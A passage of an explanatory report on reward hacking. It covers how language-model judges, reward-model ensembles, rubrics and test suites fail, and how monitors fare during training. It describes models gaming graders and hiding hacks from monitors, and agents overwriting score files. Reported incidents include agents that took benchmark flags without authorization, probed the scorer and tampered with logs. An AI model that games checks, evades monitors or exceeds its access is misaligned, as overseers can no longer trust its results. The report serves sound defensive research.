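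A rating that depends on the outcome gives the model a reason to manipulate the outcome. This is a problem for correcting a judge's first impressions by waiting for the results, as *RLHS* proposes. Farquhar and colleagues prefer advance approval, with other methods to handle single-step failures such as flattery. The drawback is that the model will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. In early 2025 they thought this drawback too serious for the systems of the day, and recommended MONA mainly as preparation for much more capable ones.

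### Withholding the model's commentary

A model judge often reads an agent's explanation of its work alongside the work, but designs differ. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes one judge of web-browsing agents that receives the agent's thoughts, its actions and the final page, and another that receives a summary of how the pages changed.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the effect of commentary on nine model judges, using 800 recorded runs of web agents. Another model rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one example, the agent had picked the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and the rewritten reasoning claimed it was the right one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success even though its input still included the wrong action.

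False claims of progress misled the judges most, raising the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V marked as successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more confident raised it by only 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting images were misled less, probably because they relied more on the screenshots. The experiment shows how these judges, all from 2025 or earlier, react to false commentary, but not how often agents would produce it without being told to.

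Withholding the reasoning removes this influence completely, but the judges then recognized fewer of the runs that had succeeded. For o4-mini, the share it recognized fell by about 13 points. *Gaming the Judge* suggests that judges had trouble understanding an action's purpose without the agent's explanation. Withholding an honest explanation may therefore lead a judge to fail good work.

The developer can instead show the text but separate it from the judge's instructions. The developer puts the submission in a marked field and instructs the judge to treat everything in that field as material to assess, never as a command. This should help against submissions that try to give the judge orders, but it protects less against false claims, because the judge's job is to assess claims.

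*Gaming the Judge* tested a related measure, a prompt that warned judges not to trust the agent's reasoning. With the warning, false claims of progress raised the pass rate for failed runs by 3 points instead of 7.5 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by 18 instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 32 instead of 36 for Pixtral-12B. The warning also made judges reject more successful runs, so it seems to have made them stricter without making them much better at telling success from failure. *Gaming the Judge* recommends a better judge that would check each claim against the screenshots, but did not build one.

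Some context has no such value as evidence. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and changed only the text around the code. The researchers attributed the same code to a leading security engineer or to a new junior developer, or attached an earlier verdict that it was safe or vulnerable. The surrounding text influenced all eight models. Alarming context often made them call code vulnerable without finding the actual flaw, and the share of their warnings that were correct hardly changed.

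A developer could withhold the author's name from the judge while losing little useful information, since the code is equally safe whoever wrote it. This is also more reliable than telling the judge to ignore the name, because Shahriar and colleagues found that standard prompt-based defenses failed to stop deliberate manipulation of this kind.

The framing of the request, for example as a check that the code meets security standards or as a search for threats, had the largest effect. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, compared with 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for authorship. A judge needs some description of its task. Locking the instructions stops the model from choosing a favorable wording, but the developer still has to find one that produces accurate verdicts.

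## How does making a grader more accurate work, and where does it stop helping?

One extra line fixed the sorting test because the developer knew what the test had missed. Nobody can list everything that a judge of legal memos misses, so developers improve such judges less directly, by collecting more human judgments, training larger reward models, combining several graders, or giving the judge better evidence. All of these can reduce grading errors on ordinary work, but reward hacking depends on the errors the grader still makes on work that a model produces after many attempts to raise its score.

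### When a rising score stops meaning better work

*Overoptimization* means optimizing against a grader so far that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Measuring real quality is expensive because people have to judge many outputs, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this *gold* model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

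They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

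Here $R$ is the average gold score, with the initial model's average set to zero. The distance $d$ measures how far optimization has moved the model's outputs:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi$ is the optimized model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the initial model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. Roughly speaking, $\alpha$ is the rate of real improvement and $\beta$ is the rate at which further optimization erodes it. Gao and colleagues fitted these constants separately for each method, and their values depend on things like the size of the proxy.

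For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, 1,000 responses give a $d$ of about 2.4, and 60,000 give about 3.2. The best-of-n gold score peaks at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$. If $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ were 1 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. Sampling more than that would raise the chosen response's proxy score but make the response worse on average. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$.

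Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000, and report that their formulas predict well. They also found that reinforcement learning has to move a model much farther than best-of-n sampling does, both to improve it and to overoptimize it, so the same $d$ doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

The fitted numbers come from GPT-3 models and are now mostly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail once models can actively manipulate a grader. Because the gold model is a substitute for people, the experiment cannot capture cases where people choose a response that merely looks right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model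 on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Ordinary random noise would not produce such a peak. Suppose a proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among outputs with the score $\hat{x}$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x}.$$

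If quality and noise vary equally, half of every extra point in the score reflects better quality. Quality still goes up, but by less than the score suggests.

Quality falls only if the grader makes larger mistakes on some of the outputs that optimization favors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to reward length. It will then also reward answers much longer than any in the data, even when the extra length no longer helps.

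Wahi gives a numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A model has only five possible outputs. Three of them make up 96% of what it initially produces, and the grader scores those three almost correctly. A fourth, at 3.5%, has a quality of 0.40 but gets a score of 0.92. The worst mistake concerns an output that appears only once in 200 attempts. Its quality is 0.10, and the grader gives it a perfect 1.00. If a developer uses this grader for best-of-n sampling, Wahi's numbers lead to these averages:

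| Outputs sampled | Average score of the chosen output | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

This grader would look accurate in a test on ordinary outputs, because the average score and the average quality differ by only 0.01. But with 1,000 samples, the developer almost always ends up with the output that the grader gets most wrong.

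Underrating a good output does less damage than overrating a bad one. The developer may lose the good output, but searching longer doesn't make underrated outputs more common among those chosen. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of error equally, so it can improve while the overrated outputs remain.

Quality can also fall from the start, as it did in Wahi's example when the grader's largest mistake was about the most common output. A developer therefore can't assume that a little optimization is safe.

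Two graders can also be equally accurate and still select different work. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, changing only the random seeds. For summaries, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, on general text, before the model learns from human judgments.)

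### Combining several graders

Combining graders into an *ensemble* should make it harder for a model to exploit any one of them, if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each give an honest piece of work 7 out of 10. They give an exploit 10, 9 and 3, because the first two share a blind spot that the third doesn't have.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine such scores. A developer can take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

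$$R=\bar{R}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar{R})^2.$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from grader $i$, $k$ is the number of graders, $\bar{R}$ is the mean score, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rules give these results:

| Work | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Exploit that fools two graders | 10, 9, 3 | 7.3 | 3 | 2.6 |
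| Exploit that fools all three | 10, 9, 9 | 9.3 | 9 | 9.2 |

When one grader detects the exploit, the mean still ranks it above the honest work, but the other two rules reject it. When the third grader also misses the exploit and gives it a 9, all three rules fail. The penalty then has little effect because the graders almost agree.

The developer also has to put the scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two responses is better, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would not change its predictions. If one grader's scores are all lower than the others', the lowest score will usually come from that grader, whatever the quality of the work. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a training term that keeps scores close to zero.

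### What ensembles achieved in experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup much like Gao's. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, and each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data but with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing disagreement among them prevented overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. Averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial model (a KL penalty) eliminated the rest without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large,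 which hurt performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion using preferences from real people. They compared ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in the later stage of training. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the initial model. Averaging the members' scores gave a win rate of 90% for the separately pretrained ensemble and 87.3% for the less varied one, compared with 85.3% for an average single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other rules, though it slightly beat the mean for smaller reward models on summaries.

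They also found five ways of raising the score that fooled every member of the ensemble. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

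The two studies' results may differ because the errors came from different sources. Random seeds and flipped labels cause errors that vary between reward models, many of which an ensemble can remove. Human data can contain patterns that mislead every model trained on it. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same wrong pattern.

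### Why adding more judges has diminishing returns

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ graders each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders, then the variance of the mean error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e})=\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}.$$

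Averaging ten graders reduces the variance of the error to a tenth of a single grader's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, 46% of the variance remains, and adding more graders can't bring it below 40%.

Correlations of about this size occur in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

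A majority vote of the nine-judge panel was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have been correct about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap across the datasets Kohli tested.

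People often disagreed about these sentences, so an "error" sometimes means siding with a sizable minority. Kohli also didn't optimize anything against the panel. Optimization would probably make the panel's errors worse, since a model that searches for high scores will tend to find mistakes that many of the judges share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)* shows this happening during training. A model trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, received the average verdict of four evaluator models as its reward. One evaluator was the model itself, and the other three came from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with more training while the average verdict kept improving.

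Afrin and Shihab prove that looking for disagreement among the graders in an ensemble can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose every grader adds two points for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were two points better, so the developer can't tell from the scores which is true. To find out, the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a known correct answer.

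They also tested small ensembles on GSM8K. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the graders chose one. On average, five graders together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one grader did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. No method of combining them did clearly better than the plain mean. Even with all five, the mean picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The experiment used one task and one very weak model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the ensemble clearly missed most of the possible improvement.

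Averaging also has theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's errors are small enough on the initial model's outputs, improvements in its score carry over to real quality. Averaging reward models from several training runs can bring the result closer to that condition by canceling their individual errors. It can't cancel a mistake that every run makes, so adding a grader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the existing ones.

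### Larger reward models and more judgments

Larger reward models are usually harder to overoptimize. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so the gold score could rise further before it started to fall. In the best-of-n formula, halving $\beta$ while keeping $\alpha$ the same doubles both the distance to the peak and the improvement at the peak. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with their largest reward models, so a developer can combine ensembles with larger models.

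Larger reward models still had this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger ones were more accurate, but at every size, the outputs a model scored highest got much lower scores from reward models built from other pretraining runs.

Gao and colleagues also found that more training data helps, but they couldn't find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified mathematical model, the greatest possible improvement in true quality is

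$$\Delta\leq\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the improvement over the initial model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible responses, $K$ is the greatest KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is small, the model can't move far enough to use everything the grader has learned. If $M$ is small, moving farther doesn't reliably improve the model, because the data contains too little information about which responses are better. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest that developers let the model move farther as the data grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

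Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, as in the experiments, multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on judgments from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and measured the best true quality each could reach. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ accounted for 57.1%. A curve based on $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

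The study used best-of-n sampling and a related method that reweights existing responses, but did not train any language models against these graders. The bound also assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing how good they are. Choosing comparisons more cleverly, as the next two methods try to do, might do better.

### Judging what the model produces now

Developers usually train the first reward model on people's judgments of the initial model's responses. As training changes the model, the reward model has to grade responses unlike those it was trained on. A developer can pause training, ask people to judge the model's current responses, train a new reward model on those judgments, and then resume.

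Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. Suppose the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$ and improves the gold score by

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right).$$

Adding up all $k$ rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\log k).$$

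Retraining therefore adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. For a fixed distance $d$, increasing the number of rounds $k$ from one to two raises the score as much as increasing it from two to four.

This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the two constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the highest achievable gold score would then grow in proportion to $k$ without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Retraining also doesn't reduce the ordinary noise that makes every score slightly too optimistic.

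New judgments can also repeat old mistakes. People who liked GPT-4o's flattering answers would probably have liked them in the next round. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model and its grader can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. This is part of a broad hypothesis, so it offers little evidence of how often this happens.

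In *adversarial training*, the developer tries to find the grader's mistakes before the model in training does. A person or another model writes bad work that gets a high score, someone labels it as bad, and the developer trains the grader on these examples. If the grader judges sorting functions, an attacker might submit the empty list with a confident explanation, then a function that works only on short lists, then one that silently drops negative numbers. Each submission the grader accepts reveals a flaw that ordinary examples may never have exposed.

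A reward model trained on adversarial examples learns only about the attacks that someone has tried. The strengthened Terminal-Bench grader and the tampering detector in REALab were not such models, but both often failed against attackers that could study them or train against them. Their failures suggest that a developer should test an improved grader with attackers that can adapt to it.

### Rubrics and assisted judges

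A *rubric* replaces one broad verdict with several specific questions. Wang and colleagues argue that a single score loses information, so that a valid proof and a made-up one may receive the same score. With separate questions, a good overall impression is less likely to determine the whole grade, and the developer can see which question the judge got wrong.

How well a rubric works depends largely on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose the rubric for the sorting task asks whether the output is in order, whether it contains the same numbers as the input, whether the code is readable, and whether it is clearly documented. A readable, documented function that always returns an empty list meets three of the four criteria, while a function that sorts correctly but is messy and undocumented meets only two. If the score is the share of criteria met, the useless function gets the higher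 score. The developer can prevent this by awarding points for style only when the output meets both correctness criteria.

Specific criteria can catch faults that tests miss, as the maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode did. But a judge can still misapply a good criterion, as in Wahi's contract-review project, where the judge rewarded keywords. A rubric also can't penalize a fault that its author didn't think of.

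Another approach is to give the judge a *critic*, a model that looks for problems in the work and reports them. This can help because checking a specific criticism is often easier than finding the problem alone. A hurried programmer might approve the function that returns an empty list, but could easily confirm a critic's report that it returns [] for [3, 1, 2].

Tools help for a similar reason. A tool that generated harder tests might have exposed more of the wrong programs that people approved in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Good records help too, as they did for the language-model judge in *Truthgate*, though the benchmark's short tasks probably made judging easier.

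A critic has blind spots too. If it comes from the same model family as the judge or was trained on similar data, it may miss the same faults. Its warnings can also mislead the judge, as alarming context did in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the critic to give evidence the judge can check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

### Better tests for programs

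A faulty test suite may accept bad work, as the original sorting test does, or reject good work, for example by requiring an error message that the instructions never mentioned. Only the first fault lets a model score higher than it deserves without tampering with the tests. The second makes honest work score too low and may also encourage cheating, as it seemed to in *EvilGenie*.

A developer adds checks to stop a grader from accepting bad work, and removes or loosens them to stop it from rejecting good work. Only adding tests may therefore fix the first problem while making the second worse. It helps to run each new test on wrong solutions and on several correct ones written in different ways.

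Adding tests can expose bad patches that passed the original tests, as it did in *UTBoost*. A developer can also generate new inputs every time the grader runs. For the sorting task, the grader could create random lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Memorizing the answers to earlier tests would not help a model pass these checks.

A few hundred random tests will almost certainly catch a function that fails on one input in 20. They can miss rarer failures, and how rare a failure is depends on how the developer generates the inputs.

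For example, a function might drop repeated numbers, so that [3, 1, 3] comes back as [1, 3]. If each test has ten random numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, and a thousand such tests would miss the fault about 96% of the time. If the numbers range from 1 to 10 instead, nearly every list contains a repeat, so a single test will almost certainly catch the fault. Varying the tests helps more than running more of the first kind. Similarly, adding judges who miss the same errors does little to make a panel more accurate.

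Generated tests also need a reliable way to determine the right answer. This is easy for sorting, where a result is correct if it is in order and contains the same items as the input. For a change to a large software project, someone has to decide what the program should do on each new input, and any mistake adds a fault to the grader.

### A correct verdict that the model can overwrite

Even a perfect grader for the sorting task, which gives full marks to every correct function and zero to every other, can be cheated if it writes its score to a file that the model can edit. The model can submit the function that returns an empty list and leave a small program running that changes the zero to full marks.

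No improvement to the grader would prevent this, because the grader made no mistake. As Wahi writes, "A more accurate judge does not replace access control." The model could also interfere before grading by replacing the perfect grader with one that passes everything. A more accurate grader helps only if the developer makes sure that it is the one that runs and that nothing changes its verdict afterward.

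## What happens when only one of the two defenses is strengthened?

If a developer locks the test file in the sorting task, the model might start returning empty lists instead of editing it. To find out whether blocking one way of cheating leads the model to use another, someone would have to run the same model with and without the lock and count both kinds of cheating in each case.

Suppose a model edits the test file in 30% of its attempts and returns an empty list in another 5%. If locking the test file raises the rate of empty lists to 25%, most of the cheating has shifted to that method, but if the rate stays at 5%, most of the cheating is gone. Every remaining cheat is an empty list in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart by looking only at those cheats. Few experiments make the full before-and-after comparison, though several test part of it.

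### Watching for a hack instead of preventing it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in environments with known loopholes. An earlier version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, used two environments, one for coding and one for medical conversations.

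In the coding environment, the model earned 3 points if its program passed every test and half a point if the program compiled. The instructions named the function that would run the tests. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the grader's. With no intervention, the model learned to exploit this in every training run on the standard problems.

In the medical environment, each patient's question came with a suggested answer that was wrong half the time. A language model graded each reply against a physician's answer. A reply that matched the physician's answer scored 1 point, and a wrong reply that agreed with the patient scored half a point, to imitate a judge that favors agreeable answers. Wong and colleagues point out that correct answers still scored highest, but a model that always sided with the patient could score 1 point on half the questions and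 half a point on the rest, averaging 0.75. A model that rarely knows the right answer would score lower by relying on its own judgment, so it makes sense that this model learned to agree.

Isolating the grader by keeping its tests in a separate process could have fixed the coding environment, where the model could replace the grader's function only because its code could redefine part of the grading program. Isolation would not have fixed the medical environment, because the scoring rule itself rewarded agreement and the judge had to read the reply.

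Wong and colleagues trained models in versions of the environments without the loopholes for comparison, but did not test isolation as a defense. For coding, removing the loophole is close to what isolation would achieve, and the models trained without it solved far more problems than models trained with the loophole and a basic monitor. The study's categories of cheating in the coding environment cover only attempts to replace the test function, so they can't show whether closing the loophole led to other kinds of cheating.

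The interventions left the loopholes open and used monitors to try to detect when the model exploited them. One monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model that judged the output. Training either penalized flagged responses or left them out. The earlier version also tried *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, to make it less likely to cheat without permission. That version reported that its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking.

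In later results, most of the coding runs with basic penalties still ended in reward hacking, because the models learned to hack in ways the monitors missed. For example, 29% of hacks in training against the judge came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored training. The judge was slightly worse at catching hacks with these explanations.

These tricks also worked on judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three other judges, so an ensemble of these judges would have shared much of the weakness.

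Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been at least that accurate before training. The model couldn't learn to cause the mistakes, because they followed no pattern. At 90% simulated accuracy, an honest attempt earned more on average than a hack, about 1.25 points compared with 0.8.

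Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with probes they also encouraged more evasion. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model learning to give only wrong answers. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the standard set, probably because the model could earn more points without hacking.

The study then applied these lessons to the medical environment and to a new one, where the model wrote short biographies and could gain points by adding false details. The improved setups used a more sensitive monitor and easier problems. They also used a more capable judge or, with probes, discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them. The table compares each monitor with unmonitored training:

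| Environment | Monitor | Reduction in hacking, basic setup | Reduction in hacking, improved setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | None | 22.4 points |
| Medical | Judge | Some | 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | None | 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | None | 86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. Improving the grader can therefore work in cases where isolating it cannot. In the coding environment, the model kept using the loophole that had been left open and learned to hide this from the monitor. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design. No intervention in their study fully stopped reward hacking without affecting performance.

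### Does cheating move to another route?

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy environments in which a monitor can detect one version of a hack but not another. Without intervention, training led to a high rate of the detectable version, and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable one. The developers tuned the environments until both happened, so we can't infer from the result how often cheating would shift to the undetectable version in environments not tuned this way.

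The read-only tests in ImpossibleBench come closer to the comparison needed. If Claude Opus 4.1 had switched to special-casing inputs whenever it couldn't edit the tests, making them read-only would not have worked as well as it did. This is evidence that, at least within a run, blocking one kind of hack does not lead the model to replace it completely with another.

Deliberate attackers are more persistent than ordinary agents. Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench keeps the answers and the verdict out of reach, and most of the successful attacks on it exploited weak tests. But those attackers had set out to beat the grader, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary agent would start looking for weak tests after finding the grader isolated.

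A bad task can also lead a model to attack an isolated grader. In early versions of the tasks for *Incident-Arena* (2026), the instructions left out criteria that a submission had to meet. The grader ran separately from the agent, but Claude Opus 5 attacked it instead of completing the task. The developers blamed their own poor construction of the environment. Clearer instructions might have removed the reason for the attack, and tighter isolation might have stopped it. This is one anecdote, and the developers report no comparison with a corrected version of the same task.

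### One weakness can lead to another

A single exploit may use several weaknesses in a row. Zheng and colleagues recorded which weakness each exploit began with and which one produced the undeserved score. In 110 exploits the two weaknesses differed, and in 106 of those they also belonged to different classes.

The most common combination, with 24 cases, began with the agent controlling something that belonged to the grader and ended with a score from an untrusted source. In the sorting task, for example, a model might alter a program that the grader uses so that the program writes full marks to the score file. Access to protected information was the first step in 69 exploits and the last in only four, while untrusted scores and fail-open grading came first in five exploits and last in 77.

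The figure of 106 is not the number of times agents moved from tampering to gaming. Isolation addresses the first and last steps of the most common combination, but not the fail-open step that ended some of the other combinations.

These chains also differ from displacement because an exploit that depends on two weaknesses fails if the developer removes either one, unless the agent finds another way to complete it. The records list the weaknesses agents used, but not what they would have done without them. But 80 of the 314 runs with reward hacking contained more than one independent exploit, so blocking one would not necessarily have prevented reward hacking in those runs.

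The typical first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the typical first success came at 76%. Agents usually did legitimate work first. They may have turned to cheating when that work stalled, but Zheng and colleagues did not try to infer motives. A developer who inspects only the starting files and the final answer could miss what happened in between.

### What exploitable graders teach

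A flawed training environment may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, describes Hacker-Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on exploitable environments. The checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents.

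Hacker-Opus refused harmful requests much as an ordinary Opus model would when nothing suggested that it was being graded. But its behavior could change when the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader. The danger therefore seems greatest in other graded tasks, including those with sound graders.

This gives developers a reason to fix every exploitable environment they train on, including those whose scores matter little. Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint can't show whether weak checks or writable graders lead to worse habits, because the comparison measures only the effect of the training as a whole.

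*Training a misaligned reward seeker* also warns that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that eliminating it will probably get harder as models become more capable. It recommends attacking training environments to find their weaknesses, monitoring what models do in training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the damage from hacks that still occur.

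### A scorer that the agents misunderstood

In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They had to exploit a designated vulnerability in each task and submit a string of text, called a flag, as proof. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarizes the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents developed a general way to cheat on the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

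Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, draw on this investigation and on OpenAI's account to explain why the agents kept going even though many had already obtained the flags without authorization. The benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they looked for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's internal grader did not perform it. The independent investigation found that agents searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Wong and colleagues describe the breach as an attempt to get the answer key.

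Keeping the scoring rule secret gave OpenAI little protection, because the agents got the flags anyway and not knowing the rule gave them a reason to investigate. If they had known that a correct flag was enough, they might have submitted the flags they had and stopped. Publishing the rule could therefore have spared outside systems, but it would not have fixed the grader's main weakness, which was that it gave full marks for cheating.

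A developer can keep test cases secret without hiding the scoring rules. In the sorting task, the developer could disclose that the output must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, and hide only the lists used in the test. A model given these rules still has to write a working function. By contrast, a check on the agent's conduct that works only while the agent is unaware of it can fail after one correct guess.

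The incident is weak evidence about secrecy in general, because nobody ran the same agents with a fully disclosed scorer. Also, most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were ones no OpenAI model had solved, and agents working on solvable tasks might have had less reason to study the scorer.

### Stronger audits and better-hidden cheating

Gans and Holden offer a theory of when audits work against an agent that can hide what it did. In their model, more frequent or stronger audits deter some cheating, but agents that still cheat work harder to hide it. The chance of catching one of these agents can therefore fall as auditing increases.

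A simplified example shows how. Suppose a cheat is worth $g=10$ points, honest work earns nothing because the agent can't solve the task, and getting caught costs $S=10$ points. The developer audits a share $p$ of runs, and an audit detects the cheat with probability $q$. If the agent spends $c$ points on hiding evidence, its expected payoff is

$$g-c-p\,q\,S.$$

An audit detects an unhidden cheat 80% of the time. The agent can spend 2 points to reduce this to 10%, which leads to the following payoffs:

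| Share of runs audited | Payoff without hiding | Payoff with hiding | Agent's choice | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
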